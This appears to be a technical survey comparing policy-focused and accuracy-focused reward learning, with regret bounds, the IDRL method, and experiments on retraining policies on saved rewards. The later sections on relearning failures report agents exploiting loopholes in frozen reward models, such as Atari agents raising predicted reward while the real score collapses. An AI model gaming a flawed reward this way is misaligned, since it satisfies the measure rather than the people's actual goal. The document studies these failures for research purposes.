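# Reward accuracy versus policy quality when learned rewards are transferred, reused or audited

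## What it means to learn a reward well enough

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that uses what people say or do to infer a numerical account of what they want. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the classical setting, a designer writes the reward by hand, which is hard. Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that people struggle to turn preferences into exact numbers, and that the numbers vary from user to user even when the environment works the same way. The system can instead ask people about their preferences, but every question takes somebody's time, and the number of questions needed depends on what will later be done with the reward.

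A *reward function* assigns each state of the environment, or each state and action, a number for how desirable it is. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, and a *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state. The reward function, the dynamics, a distribution of start states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of the field. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, and the *return* of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. *Regret* is the true return of the best policy minus that of the policy actually used. A *query* is one question to a person or expert, such as a request for a rating, a comparison of two trajectories (sequences of states and actions), or a demonstration.

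### Only differences in return matter

A policy affects the return only through where it takes the agent. Write f(s) for the *visitation frequency* of state s, meaning how often, with discounting, one expects the policy to visit s under the given dynamics. The return is then an inner product:

return = f · r = the sum over all states of f(s) × r(s)

The return depends on the policy and the dynamics only through f, and on the person's preferences only through r. If g holds the frequencies of the best policy, a policy with frequencies f has regret r · g − r · f = r · (g − f).

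For example, a household robot might start in the hallway, pick a room and tidy there forever, with γ = 0.9. The hallway has discounted frequency 1 and the chosen room has 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Tidying is worth 1 per step in the kitchen, 0.6 in the study and 0 in the nursery, but the nursery door is locked. That leaves two policies, whose returns differ by 9 × (1 − 0.6) = 3.6. The hallway's reward cancels because it enters both returns once, and the nursery's reward doesn't affect either return. Knowing that the kitchen's reward is higher than the study's is therefore enough to identify the best policy, even without knowing the size of the difference.

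With more policies, a state still drops out of all the differences in return if every plausibly best policy visits it equally often, including when none of them visits it. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) based their method for choosing queries on this observation in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*.

### Two aims for the questions

Active reward learning means learning a reward function while choosing which queries to make, and the choice can serve either of two aims. *Policy-focused querying* picks the queries that help most to find a good policy in the current environment. *Accuracy-focused querying* picks those that most reduce uncertainty about the reward function itself. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) call these the apprenticeship-learning and reward-learning objectives in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement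 Learning*, and explain why they can favour different queries. Once the learner knows that one action is better than another in some state, it may not need the exact rewards there to find a good policy, whereas a learner trying to recover the reward function will keep querying.

Regan and Boutilier measured how much learning rewards accurately can differ from learning enough to find a good policy. They generated 20 small random environments, each with ten states and five actions, and hence 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered, without noise, questions of the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", and each answer halved the interval in which that reward could lie. One rule for choosing questions was to pick the widest remaining interval. The other was to weight each interval's width by how often the current candidate policy, or its worst-case rival, would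 take that action in that state, and pick the largest result. This policy-focused rule found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions on average, with 67.8% of the original total interval length remaining. The widest-interval rule left only 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly. Under the policy-focused rule, most combinations of state and action were never queried, so their reward intervals did not narrow.

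The gap is not always so wide. Bajgar and colleagues used demonstrations from a slightly erratic expert in gridworlds (boards of square cells) with a random reward in every cell. On a ten-by-ten board with only two possible start cells, a policy-focused rule that weighted states by how often they were visited reached zero regret by step 50, while a rule that maximised information about the reward lagged behind. On an eight-by-eight board where the agent could start anywhere, policy-focused and accuracy-focused rules did about equally well on both measures. When the agent can start anywhere, most of the reward is relevant to the policy, so a policy-focused learner can ignore little of it. Recent work still pursues both aims. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs one reward model with a query rule of each kind, and both rules clearly beat random queries in a simulated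 lunar landing task.

### A bound that holds under any dynamics

Suppose the learned reward, written r̂, lies within e of the true reward r in every state. Let g be the frequencies of the truly best policy and f those of the policy that is optimal for r̂, both in the same environment. The visitation frequencies of any policy add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so swapping r for r̂ changes the return of any policy by at most e/(1 − γ). Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession1 Solutions* give this step as part of the "simulation lemma". Three inequalities then do the rest:

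- r · g ≤ r̂ · g + e/(1 − γ), by the step just taken;
- r̂ · g ≤ r̂ · f, because f is the best that any policy can do under r̂;
- r̂ · f ≤ r · f + e/(1 − γ), by the same step again.

Chained together, they give

regret = r · g − r · f ≤ 2e/(1 − γ).

The argument does not depend on the dynamics, because it uses only the sum of the frequencies, which is the same in every environment with the same discount. The guarantee for a reward that is accurate to within e everywhere therefore holds in any environment with the same states, provided that the agent can work out the optimal policy there. The guarantee weakens if the agent also has to estimate the new dynamics. For that case, the course notes *Model approximation* (2024) prove the bound with an extra term, which grows with the error in the transition probabilities and with how much future value varies between states.

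If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so this bound limits regret to a fraction 2e of that maximum. An error of 0.05 everywhere can therefore reduce the return by up to a tenth of the maximum. The constant 2 cannot be improved. Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, with true rewards of 2e and 0 and learned rewards of e for both. Because the learned rewards are tied, the agent may choose the worse action forever, losing exactly 2e at every step.

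Uniform accuracy is sufficient, but for any single environment it is far more than necessary. If the learned reward is the true reward plus 10 everywhere, e is 10 but the best policy is the same. In a less artificial example, Regan and Boutilier's learner had a provably optimal policy in random environments while two thirds of the uncertainty remained. Accuracy is needed everywhere only because the result must hold for "any dynamics". If the learned reward puts two states in the wrong order, there is some environment in which the agent must choose between staying in one and staying in the other, and it will choose the worse one.

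### Where new dynamics enter

When the dynamics change, the errors in r̂ stay where they are and the frequencies move. A finer version of the bound makes this visible. Since r̂ · (g − f) is never positive,

regret ≤ (g − f) · (r − r̂).

Each error counts in proportion to the difference between how often the best policy and the chosen policy visit the state where it occurs. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) prove the inequality for tasks of fixed length in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also note that an error in a state that is hard to reach does little harm, though this holds only while the state stays hard to reach.

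In the robot example, the reward model estimates a reward of 0.8 for the nursery, which nobody has ever rated. The regret is zero in the original house. Then the kitchen closes for repairs and someone unlocks the nursery. The robot now chooses the nursery (0.8) over the study (0.6) and earns 0 when it could have earned 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, so its regret is 5.4. The finer bound allows a regret of 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, and the uniform bound allows 2 × 0.8/0.1 = 16.

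*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) shows what this implies for reward transfer, which means optimising a reward learned in a source environment to get a policy for a target environment. Accuracy matters at the states and actions that either the truly optimal policy or the policy induced by the learned reward visits often in the target. The induced policy depends on the errors in the learned reward, as when the robot goes to the nursery because its reward model overrates the nursery. To determine in advance where the reward must be accurate, a learner therefore has to include the places its own errors might lead it.

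### Two reasons why a reward stays wrong

The guess of 0.8 could have gone uncorrected for two reasons. The person may have been willing to answer a question about the nursery, but the learner expected no benefit from asking. Or the learner may have had only demonstrations from the house with the locked door, where the expert walks to the kitchen whatever the nursery is worth. In the second case, a million more demonstrations would not change the guess. Part of a reward is *identifiable* if unlimited data from a given environment would determine it. The nursery's reward is not identifiable from demonstrations in that house.

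Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations, but many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations. Metelli and colleagues observe that an expert's choice shows that the chosen action is best, but not how bad the others are. Demonstrations reveal more when the expert sometimes errs, and errs less when more is at stake. Even so, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that demonstrations from one such expert in one environment are not enough to determine the reward, whereas those from several experts who pursue the same reward under suitably different dynamics can determine it up to an added constant. Some methods get a unique reward from a single environment because the researcher stipulates a rule for choosing one. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*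 (2026), for instance, imposes a normalisation that selects one reward among all those that fit, which adds no information about the expert.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a common argument for learning rewards, which is that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless but leave the reward transferable. This is true of the true reward, but not always of a reward inferred from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of expert behaviour, the inferred reward is too ambiguous to guarantee the right optimal policies when the dynamics change, however slightly. Much of this ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which alters a reward without changing the optimal policy in the source environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered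 via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an extra condition under which a single expert is enough to guarantee transfer under local changes to the dynamics.

Changing the start distribution shows how the two causes of error can occur separately. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls transfer to new start states trivial to guarantee, which is true in its setting, where the learner has the expert's full policy. Transfer is harder for a learner with a limited budget. In the gridworld with two start cells, a rule that weights its questions by visits from those cells gives little weight to the rest of the board. A third start cell could then expose errors that a few more questions would have removed.

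If a question was never asked, someone can ask it later, as long as the person is still there to answer and the mistake has not already done its damage. If the environment could not have supplied the answer, more of the same data does not help, and accuracy-focused querying is no better than policy-focused querying. The learner then needs a different environment, a different kind of question or an added assumption. A different kind of question is often the easiest option. For example, a person can rate the nursery directly even when its door is locked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the weak identifiability of rewards from demonstrations as one reason to prefer interactive feedback.

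### What happens to the reward afterwards

The least demanding later use of a learned reward is to train a new policy in the same environment. The dynamics and start states are unchanged, so a reward that ranked the plausible policies correctly still has the right optimum. But early in training, the new policy often visits states that the old policy had long stopped visiting, and the saved reward has to guide it out of them.

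New dynamics shift the visitation frequencies, as the robot's house did. A new discount factor also shifts them, by giving distant states more or less weight, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that there is no guarantee in this case either.

When the task changes, part of the true reward changes too. The learner carries over the other part, such as a person's standing wish that the robot not break things, and adds it to the reward for the new task. An error in the carried-over part can have no effect on the agent's behavior in one task but determine it in the next, because each task gives the agent reasons to visit different states.

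A new input distribution changes which cases come in but not the rules of the environment. This is usual for language models, where a reward model scores answers to prompts that rarely match the training prompts exactly. Transfer then depends on *coverage*, or how well the training data include the states on which the reward will later be used. The error bound in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that a state's weight in the target data, divided by its weight in the source data, stay below some finite number. A state that occurs in the target data but never in the source data violates this condition.

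Finally, an auditor may not want a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues list the ability to evaluate the reward model in isolation as an advantage of learning the reward separately, and Bajgar and colleagues mention researchers who infer rewards to understand mice in a maze or the preferences of drivers. For these uses, errors matter even in states that a policy would rarely visit. An auditor may reasonably ask how bad the reward model takes a collision to be, even if every sensible policy avoids collisions, and policy-focused querying is likely to have skipped that question. The auditor also faces the identifiability problem, since two rewards can differ in every state and still lead to the same behaviour. Telling whether such a difference matters requires a measure of distance between rewards that ignores harmless differences.

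## Asking only which policy is best: Information Directed Reward Learning

Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) is a policy-focused method that Lindner and colleagues designed for settings where running the agent in its environment takes few resources but an expert's time is expensive.

Information Directed Reward Learning introduces its method with a small gridworld containing four foods. A robot collects food for a person, but it can make only four moves and cannot pass through walls. It doesn't know how much the person likes each food, but it can ask for ratings. More food is always better, so only two routes are worth considering. Both collect the cherry and miss the pear, but one also collects the apple and the other the corn.

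The example has no reward values, so suppose that the cherry is worth 1, the apple 3, the corn 2 and the pear 6. The robot first guesses 2 for each food and is equally unsure about all of them. Getting every value right takes four ratings, whereas IDRL needs only two.

### How the method chooses a question

The learner must track its uncertainty about each reward, so it keeps a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate. In the exact version of IDRL, this distribution is a Gaussian process, a model in which the rewards of any set of states follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are, determines how much a rating of one state reveals about another. The learner updates the distribution after each answer using Bayes' rule.

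Next the learner lists a few policies that might be best. To find each one, it samples a complete reward function from its current distribution and computes the policy that would be optimal if that reward were true. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, selects each policy with roughly the probability that it is best under the current distribution. Lindner and colleagues usually drew five candidates and redrew them before every question. In the food world, every draw yields either the apple route or the corn route.

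From the list, the learner takes the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain. If their visitation frequencies are f and f′, write v = f − f′. The difference in return is then v · r, and its variance is

Var(v · r) = v · Σv,

where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the rewards. States that both policies visit equally often have v = 0 and drop out.

The last step is to pick the query that is most informative about this difference. With normal distributions, that is the query that leaves the smallest variance. Many kinds of query amount to asking for a weighted sum of rewards, with weights c. A rating of one state puts weight 1 on that state, and a comparison of two states puts 1 on the first and −1 on the second. If the noise in the answers has variance n², an answer lowers the variance of the difference by

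(v · Σc)² / (c · Σc + n²).

This formula does not depend on what the answer is, so the learner can rank all possible queries before anybody replies. It then asks the best one, updates its distribution and repeats the process with new candidates. When it has no queries left, it trains a policy on its average estimate of the reward.

In the food world, suppose the values of the four foods are independent, each with variance s², and the ratings are exact. The apple has v = 1, the corn has v = −1, and the cherry and pear have v = 0, so the difference between the two routes' returns has variance 2s². A rating of the apple reduces this variance to s², and a rating of the corn then reduces it to zero. A rating of the cherry or pear would not change it. The learner now knows that the apple is worth 1 more than the corn, so it collects the cherry and the apple. It expects a return of 5 but gets 4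 because it still overrates the cherry. That error is harmless as long as every good route includes the cherry.

The learner could instead choose the query that reveals most about which policy is best. Lindner and colleagues decided against this because it requires a distribution over all possible policies and would also use questions to separate policies whose returns hardly differ. Trying to estimate each candidate policy's return separately would lead the learner to ask about the cherry again.

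### Lower regret without a better reward model

The largest gains came in two corridor tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A simulated robot, either a swimmer made of jointed links or a four-legged "ant", had to move along a corridor of 13 cells and stop at a goal cell. A simulated expert rated short clips of movement by how fast the robot was moving towards the goal. After 20 ratings, Lindner and colleagues trained a policy on the learned reward and estimated its regret:

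| Rule for choosing the 20 queries | Regret, Swimmer | Regret, Ant |
|---|---|---|
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| Random choice | 11.8 | 15 |
| Expected improvement (seeks states with high reward) | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Information gain on the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |

The accuracy-focused rule, in the last row of the table, did no better than random choice. The rival rules spread their questions roughly evenly across the reachable parts of the corridor. IDRL first asked about clips near the starting position, then about places further along as its policy learned to move. The first two rows show how much IDRL's results depend on keeping the candidates up to date. Those updates also make the method slow, and a full run took about 40 hours, compared with two to three for the rival rules.

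IDRL achieved lower regret without learning a more accurate reward model. In the corridors, Lindner and colleagues compared the direction of the learned reward weights with that of the true weights and found that IDRL's were not necessarily closer. In their small environments, IDRL's reward usually had a higher squared error, averaged over all states, than its rivals' rewards, even though its policies were better.

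In one of these environments, a row of 20 states, such errors collect in the first ten, where the agent moves right whatever it does. Questions about those ten states help little in identifying the best policy, so IDRL gives them low priority. If someone later gave the agent control over its movements there, the errors would begin to affect its choices.

IDRL's advantage in regret was smaller or absent in other tasks. In a simple highway driving simulator, information gain on the reward did nearly as well as IDRL. Lindner and colleagues also built a version of IDRL with a neural network as its reward model and tested it on eight standard MuJoCo tasks, with 1,400 simulated comparisons in each. Averaged over the tasks, IDRL learned good policies significantly faster. It was clearly ahead in Hopper, about level in Walker2d, and worse than random choice in a few tasks, including HalfCheetah,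 where they had tuned its settings.

Part of this variation may have little to do with the selection rule. IDRL could choose among clips produced by its candidate policies, while the methods it was compared with could not. Without those clips, IDRL did worse in most tasks but better in Swimmer, and Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variance comes from which queries are available. Each result is based on only five runs, and in all their experiments a program answered the queries instead of a person.

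### Other ways to ask about policies

Before IDRL, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) had already built a method on the idea that wrong rewards can produce right behaviour. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, a robot shows a user two paths and asks which is better. The user's cost for a path is a weighted sum of features, and the robot has to learn the weights from the answers. In a driving task, Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of weights and measured how far each was from the true set. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the cost of the resulting paths clustered around a few values, because many different weights lead to nearly the same drive.

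Their rule therefore prioritizes mistakes that would lead to high-cost paths. Suppose that path P is optimal under one set of weights and path Q under another. The regret of P under Q's weights is P's cost divided by Q's cost, both measured with Q's weights. If P costs 15 and Q costs 10, the regret is 1.5. The robot adds the regret of P under Q's weights to that of Q under P's weights, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both sets of weights, and shows the user the pair with the highest score. The user's choice then provides evidence against one of the two sets of weights. The user also tends to see a large difference between the two paths, which makes the question easier to answer.

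In simulations by Wilde and colleagues, the maximum-regret rule learned the desired behaviour from fewer queries than a rule that maximises information about the weights. Lindner and colleagues got worse results when they implemented the maximum-regret rule themselves, and they could not trace the cause because the original code was not public.

Wilde and colleagues also report better predictions for scenarios that were not part of the learning, but this claim is about how to measure the result. The error in the weights is the same in every scenario, so it cannot show where a wrong weight will produce a bad path, whereas the error in path cost can be computed for each scenario. This is a good reason to test a learned reward by the behaviour it produces in each new setting, but it is not evidence that maximum-regret queries yield rewards that transfer well.

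*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) explicitly distinguishes the two aims. It defines "reward learning" as learning the reward of every possible trajectory, and "reward optimization" as finding the single best trajectory in a fixed environment. For example, someone fitting a walking aid to a patient needs to find the most comfortable gait and doesn't need to know which of two uncomfortable gaits is worse. The paper's rule for reward learning picks the comparison that reveals most about the whole reward function. For reward optimization, it adds the constraint that one of the two trajectories must be the learner's current best guess.

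Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules in three simulated tasks, with up to 200 comparisons and 50 runs per task. The constrained rule predicted preferences between varied trajectories poorly, but it had the lowest regret early on in a driving task and throughout a swimming task. The two rules were about level in a simple throwing task. In the driving task, the unconstrained rule did better after enough questions. Their explanation is that the constrained rule may stop exploring a region it wrongly believes to be poor, even if the best trajectory lies there. Policy-focused questions can therefore lead to a worse policy even when the environment never changes, if the learner narrows its search too early.

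An odd result in earlier work provides further support. Many methods ask people to compare the clips on which several reward models disagree most, yet these comparisons often help barely more than random ones. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to where the clips come from. In a simple navigation task, they found that the usual rules tended to select clips from places that the agent's current policy did not visit, so the answers improved the reward model in places where the agent was not learning. They call this query-policy misalignment and address it by picking clips at random from the agent's most recent trajectories, the last ten in most tasks.

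With 100 comparisons in a simulated walking task, their full method scored 803 on average. PEBBLE, which it builds on, scored 389, and an agent trained on the true reward scored 949. The full method also changes which experience the agent trains on and cuts the clips into extra training data, so this gap does not measure the effect of query choice alone. But adding only the new query rule to PEBBLE also improved results considerably in three tasks. When Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the clips from the agent's whole history instead, performance fell. The evidence is weaker in tasks with a robot arm. The success rate for unlocking a door was 80% against 74%, with a standard deviation of about 38 points over five runs.

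Hu and colleagues also show that the average error in the estimated value of the current policy is at most ε/(1 − γ) + α. Here α is the error made in estimating values from the learned reward, and ε is the average error of that reward over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Unlike the error in the uniform bound, ε doesn't include errors in places the policy doesn't go, so their rule doesn't protect against those errors. If new dynamics send the agent elsewhere, a small ε in the old environment doesn't guarantee accurate value estimates in the new one.

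### When a wall opens

The robot that asked about the apple and the corn can go wrong if a wall opens and lets it fetch the pear, which takes all four of its moves. It still estimates 2 + 3 = 5 for the cherry and apple together and 2 for the pear, so it keeps to its old route. The true values are 4 and 6, so it loses 2 on every trip. It overrates the cherry by 1 and underrates the pear by 4, but neither error mattered while the wall was closed. A learner that had asked all four questions would have switched to the pear at once.

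One defence of policy-focused querying is that the robot can ask again. It doesn't have to start over, because its distribution over rewards is still valid and only the visitation frequencies have changed. It recomputes the candidate policies for the new layout and finds that the pear's value now affects which policy is best. From one rating it learns that the pear is worth 6, which is more than 5, so it changes its route. It has asked three questions instead of four, and would have needed only two if the wall had never opened.

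The saving is not guaranteed. The uncertain difference is now the value of the cherry plus 3, minus the value of the pear, and the robot is equally unsure about the two fruits, so IDRL's rule ranks the two questions equally. If the robot asks about the cherry first, it learns that its old route is worth 4, which is still more than its guess of 2 for the pear, and it needs a fourth question. It then ends up asking as many questions as the learner that seeks every value from the start.

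To ask again later, the learner also needs a record of its uncertainty. The robot estimates a reward of 2 for both the corn and the pear, but the corn estimate is based on an answer, while the pear estimate is a guess. If someone saves only the average of the reward distribution, the record no longer shows that the pear is the food to ask about.

Even a learner with the full distribution may fail to ask if it is too confident. If its uncertainty about each unrated fruit has a standard deviation of 2, the pear route is best in about 14% of Thompson samples, and a list of five candidates omits it a little less than half the time. With a standard deviation of 1, the pear route is best in under 2% of samples, and about nine lists in ten omit it. A learner that stops once all its candidates agree would then usually stop without asking.

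### When asking again comes too late

Whether it pays to postpone questions depends on how likely the change is and how soon somebody notices it. Let one question cost as much as one unit of reward, let p be the probability that the wall ever opens, and let n be the number of trips the robot makes before it asks again. Asking about everything at the start costs 4. Asking later costs 2 for the first two questions and, if the wall opens, 1 for the question about the pear and 2n in lost reward. Postponing is therefore cheaper on average when

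p × (1 + 2n) < 2.

If the robot asks before its first trip through the new layout, n is 0 and postponing is better even if the wall is certain to open. If it makes one trip first, postponing is better only when p is below two thirds, and after ten trips that threshold is under 10%.

The delay could easily be long because this kind of loss is hard to see. The robot keeps bringing a cherry and an apple, and the person has no sign that a pear was available. The robot can't detect the loss either, because it observes no reward that could fall short of what it expected. Someone has to notice the open wall and update the model the robot uses to compute its routes. In IDRL this means running the candidate policies in the new environment. Lindner and colleagues assume that such interaction requires few resources, and they acknowledge that this isn't true in many applications.

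An overrated state causes the opposite problem. Suppose the opening lets the robot add the pear to its usual trip, but the person is allergic to pears, so the pear's true value is −20. The robot now expects 7 instead of 5 and brings the pear on its first trip. The mistake is easy to notice this time, but that one trip has already done far more harm than asking the two skipped questions would have. When a single error can do this much damage, the agent has to ask before it acts in the changed environment.

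The reply fails if there is nobody left to ask. The robot then loses 2 on every trip for as long as the wall stays open, and the only effort that matters is the effort of asking about the pear earlier. Hu and colleagues' experiments hint at how much policy-focused methods can rely on continued access to the overseer. In some complex tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk or run, their agent at first learned faster than one trained on the true reward, but its progress stalled after the feedback stopped. When they supplied more feedback and spread it over all of training, the agent often kept its lead. They changed the amount and timing together, so the experiment does not show which made the difference. The dynamics also stayed the same throughout.

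### Planning for more than one environment

IDRL assumes that the goal is a good policy in a single environment, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that it "might not be best for learning a reward model that generalizes well." Yet their case for learning a reward at all rests partly on the familiar argument that policies transfer poorly between environments. Because IDRL learns only what the current environment requires, it gives up part of the advantage that learned rewards have over policies in transfer.

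"Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning" suggests that future versions of the method could look for a reward model that leads to good policies over a *distribution* of environments. In the food world, the learner could treat the wall as equally likely to be closed or open. Candidate policies for the open layout would then include the trip to the pear, so the learner would have a reason to ask about the pear before the wall opened. The cherry would matter too, because it is on one route in the open layout but not the other. In a world this small, two layouts make every food relevant, and most of the saving over accuracy-focused querying disappears. In a larger world, many states might be irrelevant in every layout the learner considers, and it could still skip asking about those.

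The proposal doesn't require accuracy everywhere, but someone has to specify the distribution of environments. If the designer knows which environment comes next, they can put all the weight on it, and the learner can choose its questions for that environment. If the designer leaves out the layout with the open wall, the learner will again ask only two questions and have to guess about the pear.

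## Training a new policy on a saved reward in the same environment

People might train a new policy on a saved reward in the same environment because they want to use a more powerful learning algorithm or a different network architecture (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*). But the new policy can do far worse than the old one.

For example, suppose the household robot again starts in the hallway and can tidy either the kitchen, worth 1 per step, or the garage, worth 0. The learned reward correctly values the kitchen at 1 but values the garage, which nobody has rated, at 1.5. The old policy settled on the kitchen early in training and never tried the garage, so it earns the full true reward of 9. A new policy that begins with random movements soon finds the garage and stays there, earning 13.5 under the learned reward but a true reward of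 0.

The earlier regret bounds apply to the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The old policy was never optimal for that reward. It did well because its training stopped at a good point, which is only weak evidence that the reward is right.

### Testing a reward by relearning

McKinney and colleagues measured how well a learned reward works without the policy that grew up with it. In their experiments a policy called the sampler acts in the environment, and a program compares randomly chosen pairs of short segments of its behaviour. A neural network fits a reward to the comparisons, the sampler trains on that reward, and the cycle repeats. The program's answers contain some noise. If R₁ and R₂ are the true rewards summed over two segments, it prefers the first with probability

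1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

After the last round, the researchers freeze the reward and use it to train a new, randomly initialised policy, called the relearner. They then score the relearner and the sampler on the true reward. A relearning failure occurs when the relearner earns a low true return even though the sampler did well.

McKinney and colleagues' main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forwards and loses reward for large actions. Each reward-learning run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, spread evenly over 50 rounds. They varied the total number of steps the sampler took in the environment, up to 8 million. For each total, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each of the ten rewards, using the sampler's algorithm and settings.

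A larger budget raised the sampler's return but lowered the relearners' return, so selecting rewards by the sampler's return would have meant retraining on the worst ones.

McKinney and colleagues looked for the cause in the comparisons. In an example dataset from the 8-million-step budget, most segments had a high true reward, while a dataset from a 1-million-step budget covered low and high rewards much more evenly. With 50 rounds, the sampler trains for 160,000 steps between batches of comparisons under the large budget and 20,000 under the small one. Under the large budget, it therefore stops behaving clumsily within a few rounds, and few of the 2,000 comparisons include clumsy behavior.

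McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the network then overfits to good running and provides a poor training signal for a policy that cannot run yet. The sampler had learned to run under earlier versions of the reward, whereas the relearner has only the final version. The hypothesis fits the data, but they did not test it directly, for instance by putting more low-reward segments back into the large-budget dataset.

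### Averaging away a false peak

A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows the garage problem in a gridworld. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides a 20-by-20 board into an inner and an outer room, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The sampler spends most of its time in the inner room, so the comparisons include little data from the outer room, and the network's output for outer cells is close to arbitrary. When an outer cell scores higher than every inner cell, the best policy under the learned reward is to leave the inner room.

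Across 20 runs with a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues instead averaged five networks, each fitted to a different resample of the comparisons, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so evaluating them alone would not have revealed the benefit.

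A rough calculation shows why averaging can work so well. Suppose that the network's errors in the 200 outer cells are independent and normally distributed, and that a cell needs an error of at least two standard deviations to score higher than the inner room. With one network, there is a 99% chance that at least one cell does. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by √5, so a cell now needs an error of about 4.5 standard deviations, and the chance falls below 0.1%. This assumes that the networks' errors are independent of each other. If all five networks make the same mistake about the outer room, averaging will not remove it.

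The gridworld experiment does not test whether poor guidance early in training explains the HalfCheetah result, because McKinney and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly, without trial and error. The relearner failed only when the learned reward peaked in the wrong place.

The same shortcut may explain why training the sampler for longer did not hurt the relearners on a 10-by-10 board with a reward of 10 in one corner, even though the learned reward drifted further from the true one by a standard measure of distance. If longer sampler training mainly removes the guidance that a beginner needs, a relearner that skips that stage will not do worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest instead that, in such a small world, the sampler either finds the best policy for the learned reward in every round, so the relearner matches it, or explores so little that reward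 learning fails. Under either explanation, the evidence for the budget effect comes from one simulated robot with a simple reward.

### Loopholes that stay open

Relearning failures were known before these experiments. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games with demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of clips less than two seconds long. To check the learned rewards, they froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

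A new agent trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had learned alongside their reward models. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which Ibarz and colleagues had included because they are hard to explore. As training went on, the model's predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly.

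Such loopholes also appeared during ordinary training, but they did not last. Once the agent exploited one often enough, the behaviour showed up in the clips, the annotator (usually a program that knew the game's score) marked it down, and the next version of the reward model corrected it. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback. Asking for more feedback is therefore a remedy here, provided that somebody gives it while the new policy trains. A person who saves a reward to avoid further questions loses this protection.

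Starting the new policy from a competent one does not remove the risk either. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a robot that had to open a target drawer and leave another one alone. Its starting policy came from supervised training, without any learned reward. Further training on a fixed visual reward called Robometer increased the share of attempts in which the robot failed the task and opened the wrong drawer. The increase ranged from 9.2 to 13.5 percentage points across five training runs. Five runs that rewarded actual completion of the task changed this share by −0.4 to +4.1 points. When these runs were pooled with three more per reward on a second machine, the difference between the two rewards was 8.3 ± 3.3 points.

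### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem, partly because of how modern methods save computation. Classical methods train a policy to completion after every change to the reward, so each reward has already been through something like a relearning test. Newer methods alternate between small changes to the reward and small changes to the policy. This requires far less interaction with the environment, but the final reward has only been used to improve a policy that was already close to the expert.

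Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, retrained policies on such final rewards in the environment where they had collected the demonstrations. In Ant, the new policy's return was negative. In Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, it stopped improving well short of good performance. Three changes to the reward learning together gave much better results:

- the reward network keeps training on the behaviour of all past policies, instead of only the latest;
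- the reward is an average over five networks, each with data from its own policy;
- the policy occasionally restarts from random behaviour while the reward is still changing.

All of them give the reward network data from a wider range of states, and the restarts in particular add the clumsy behaviour that was scarce in the large HalfCheetah datasets.

Sapora and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that a reward can have the right optimum and still be hard to learn from. Potential shaping doesn't change the best policy, but it can make learning much faster or slower. They added a shaping term built from the expert's estimates of how good each state is, which helped in Ant but hindered training in Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. They suggest this is because the expert's estimates are accurate only in states the expert visits, and a new policy visits different states at first. When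 they instead selected the shaping term by how fast a policy learned early in training, learning improved in all four environments.

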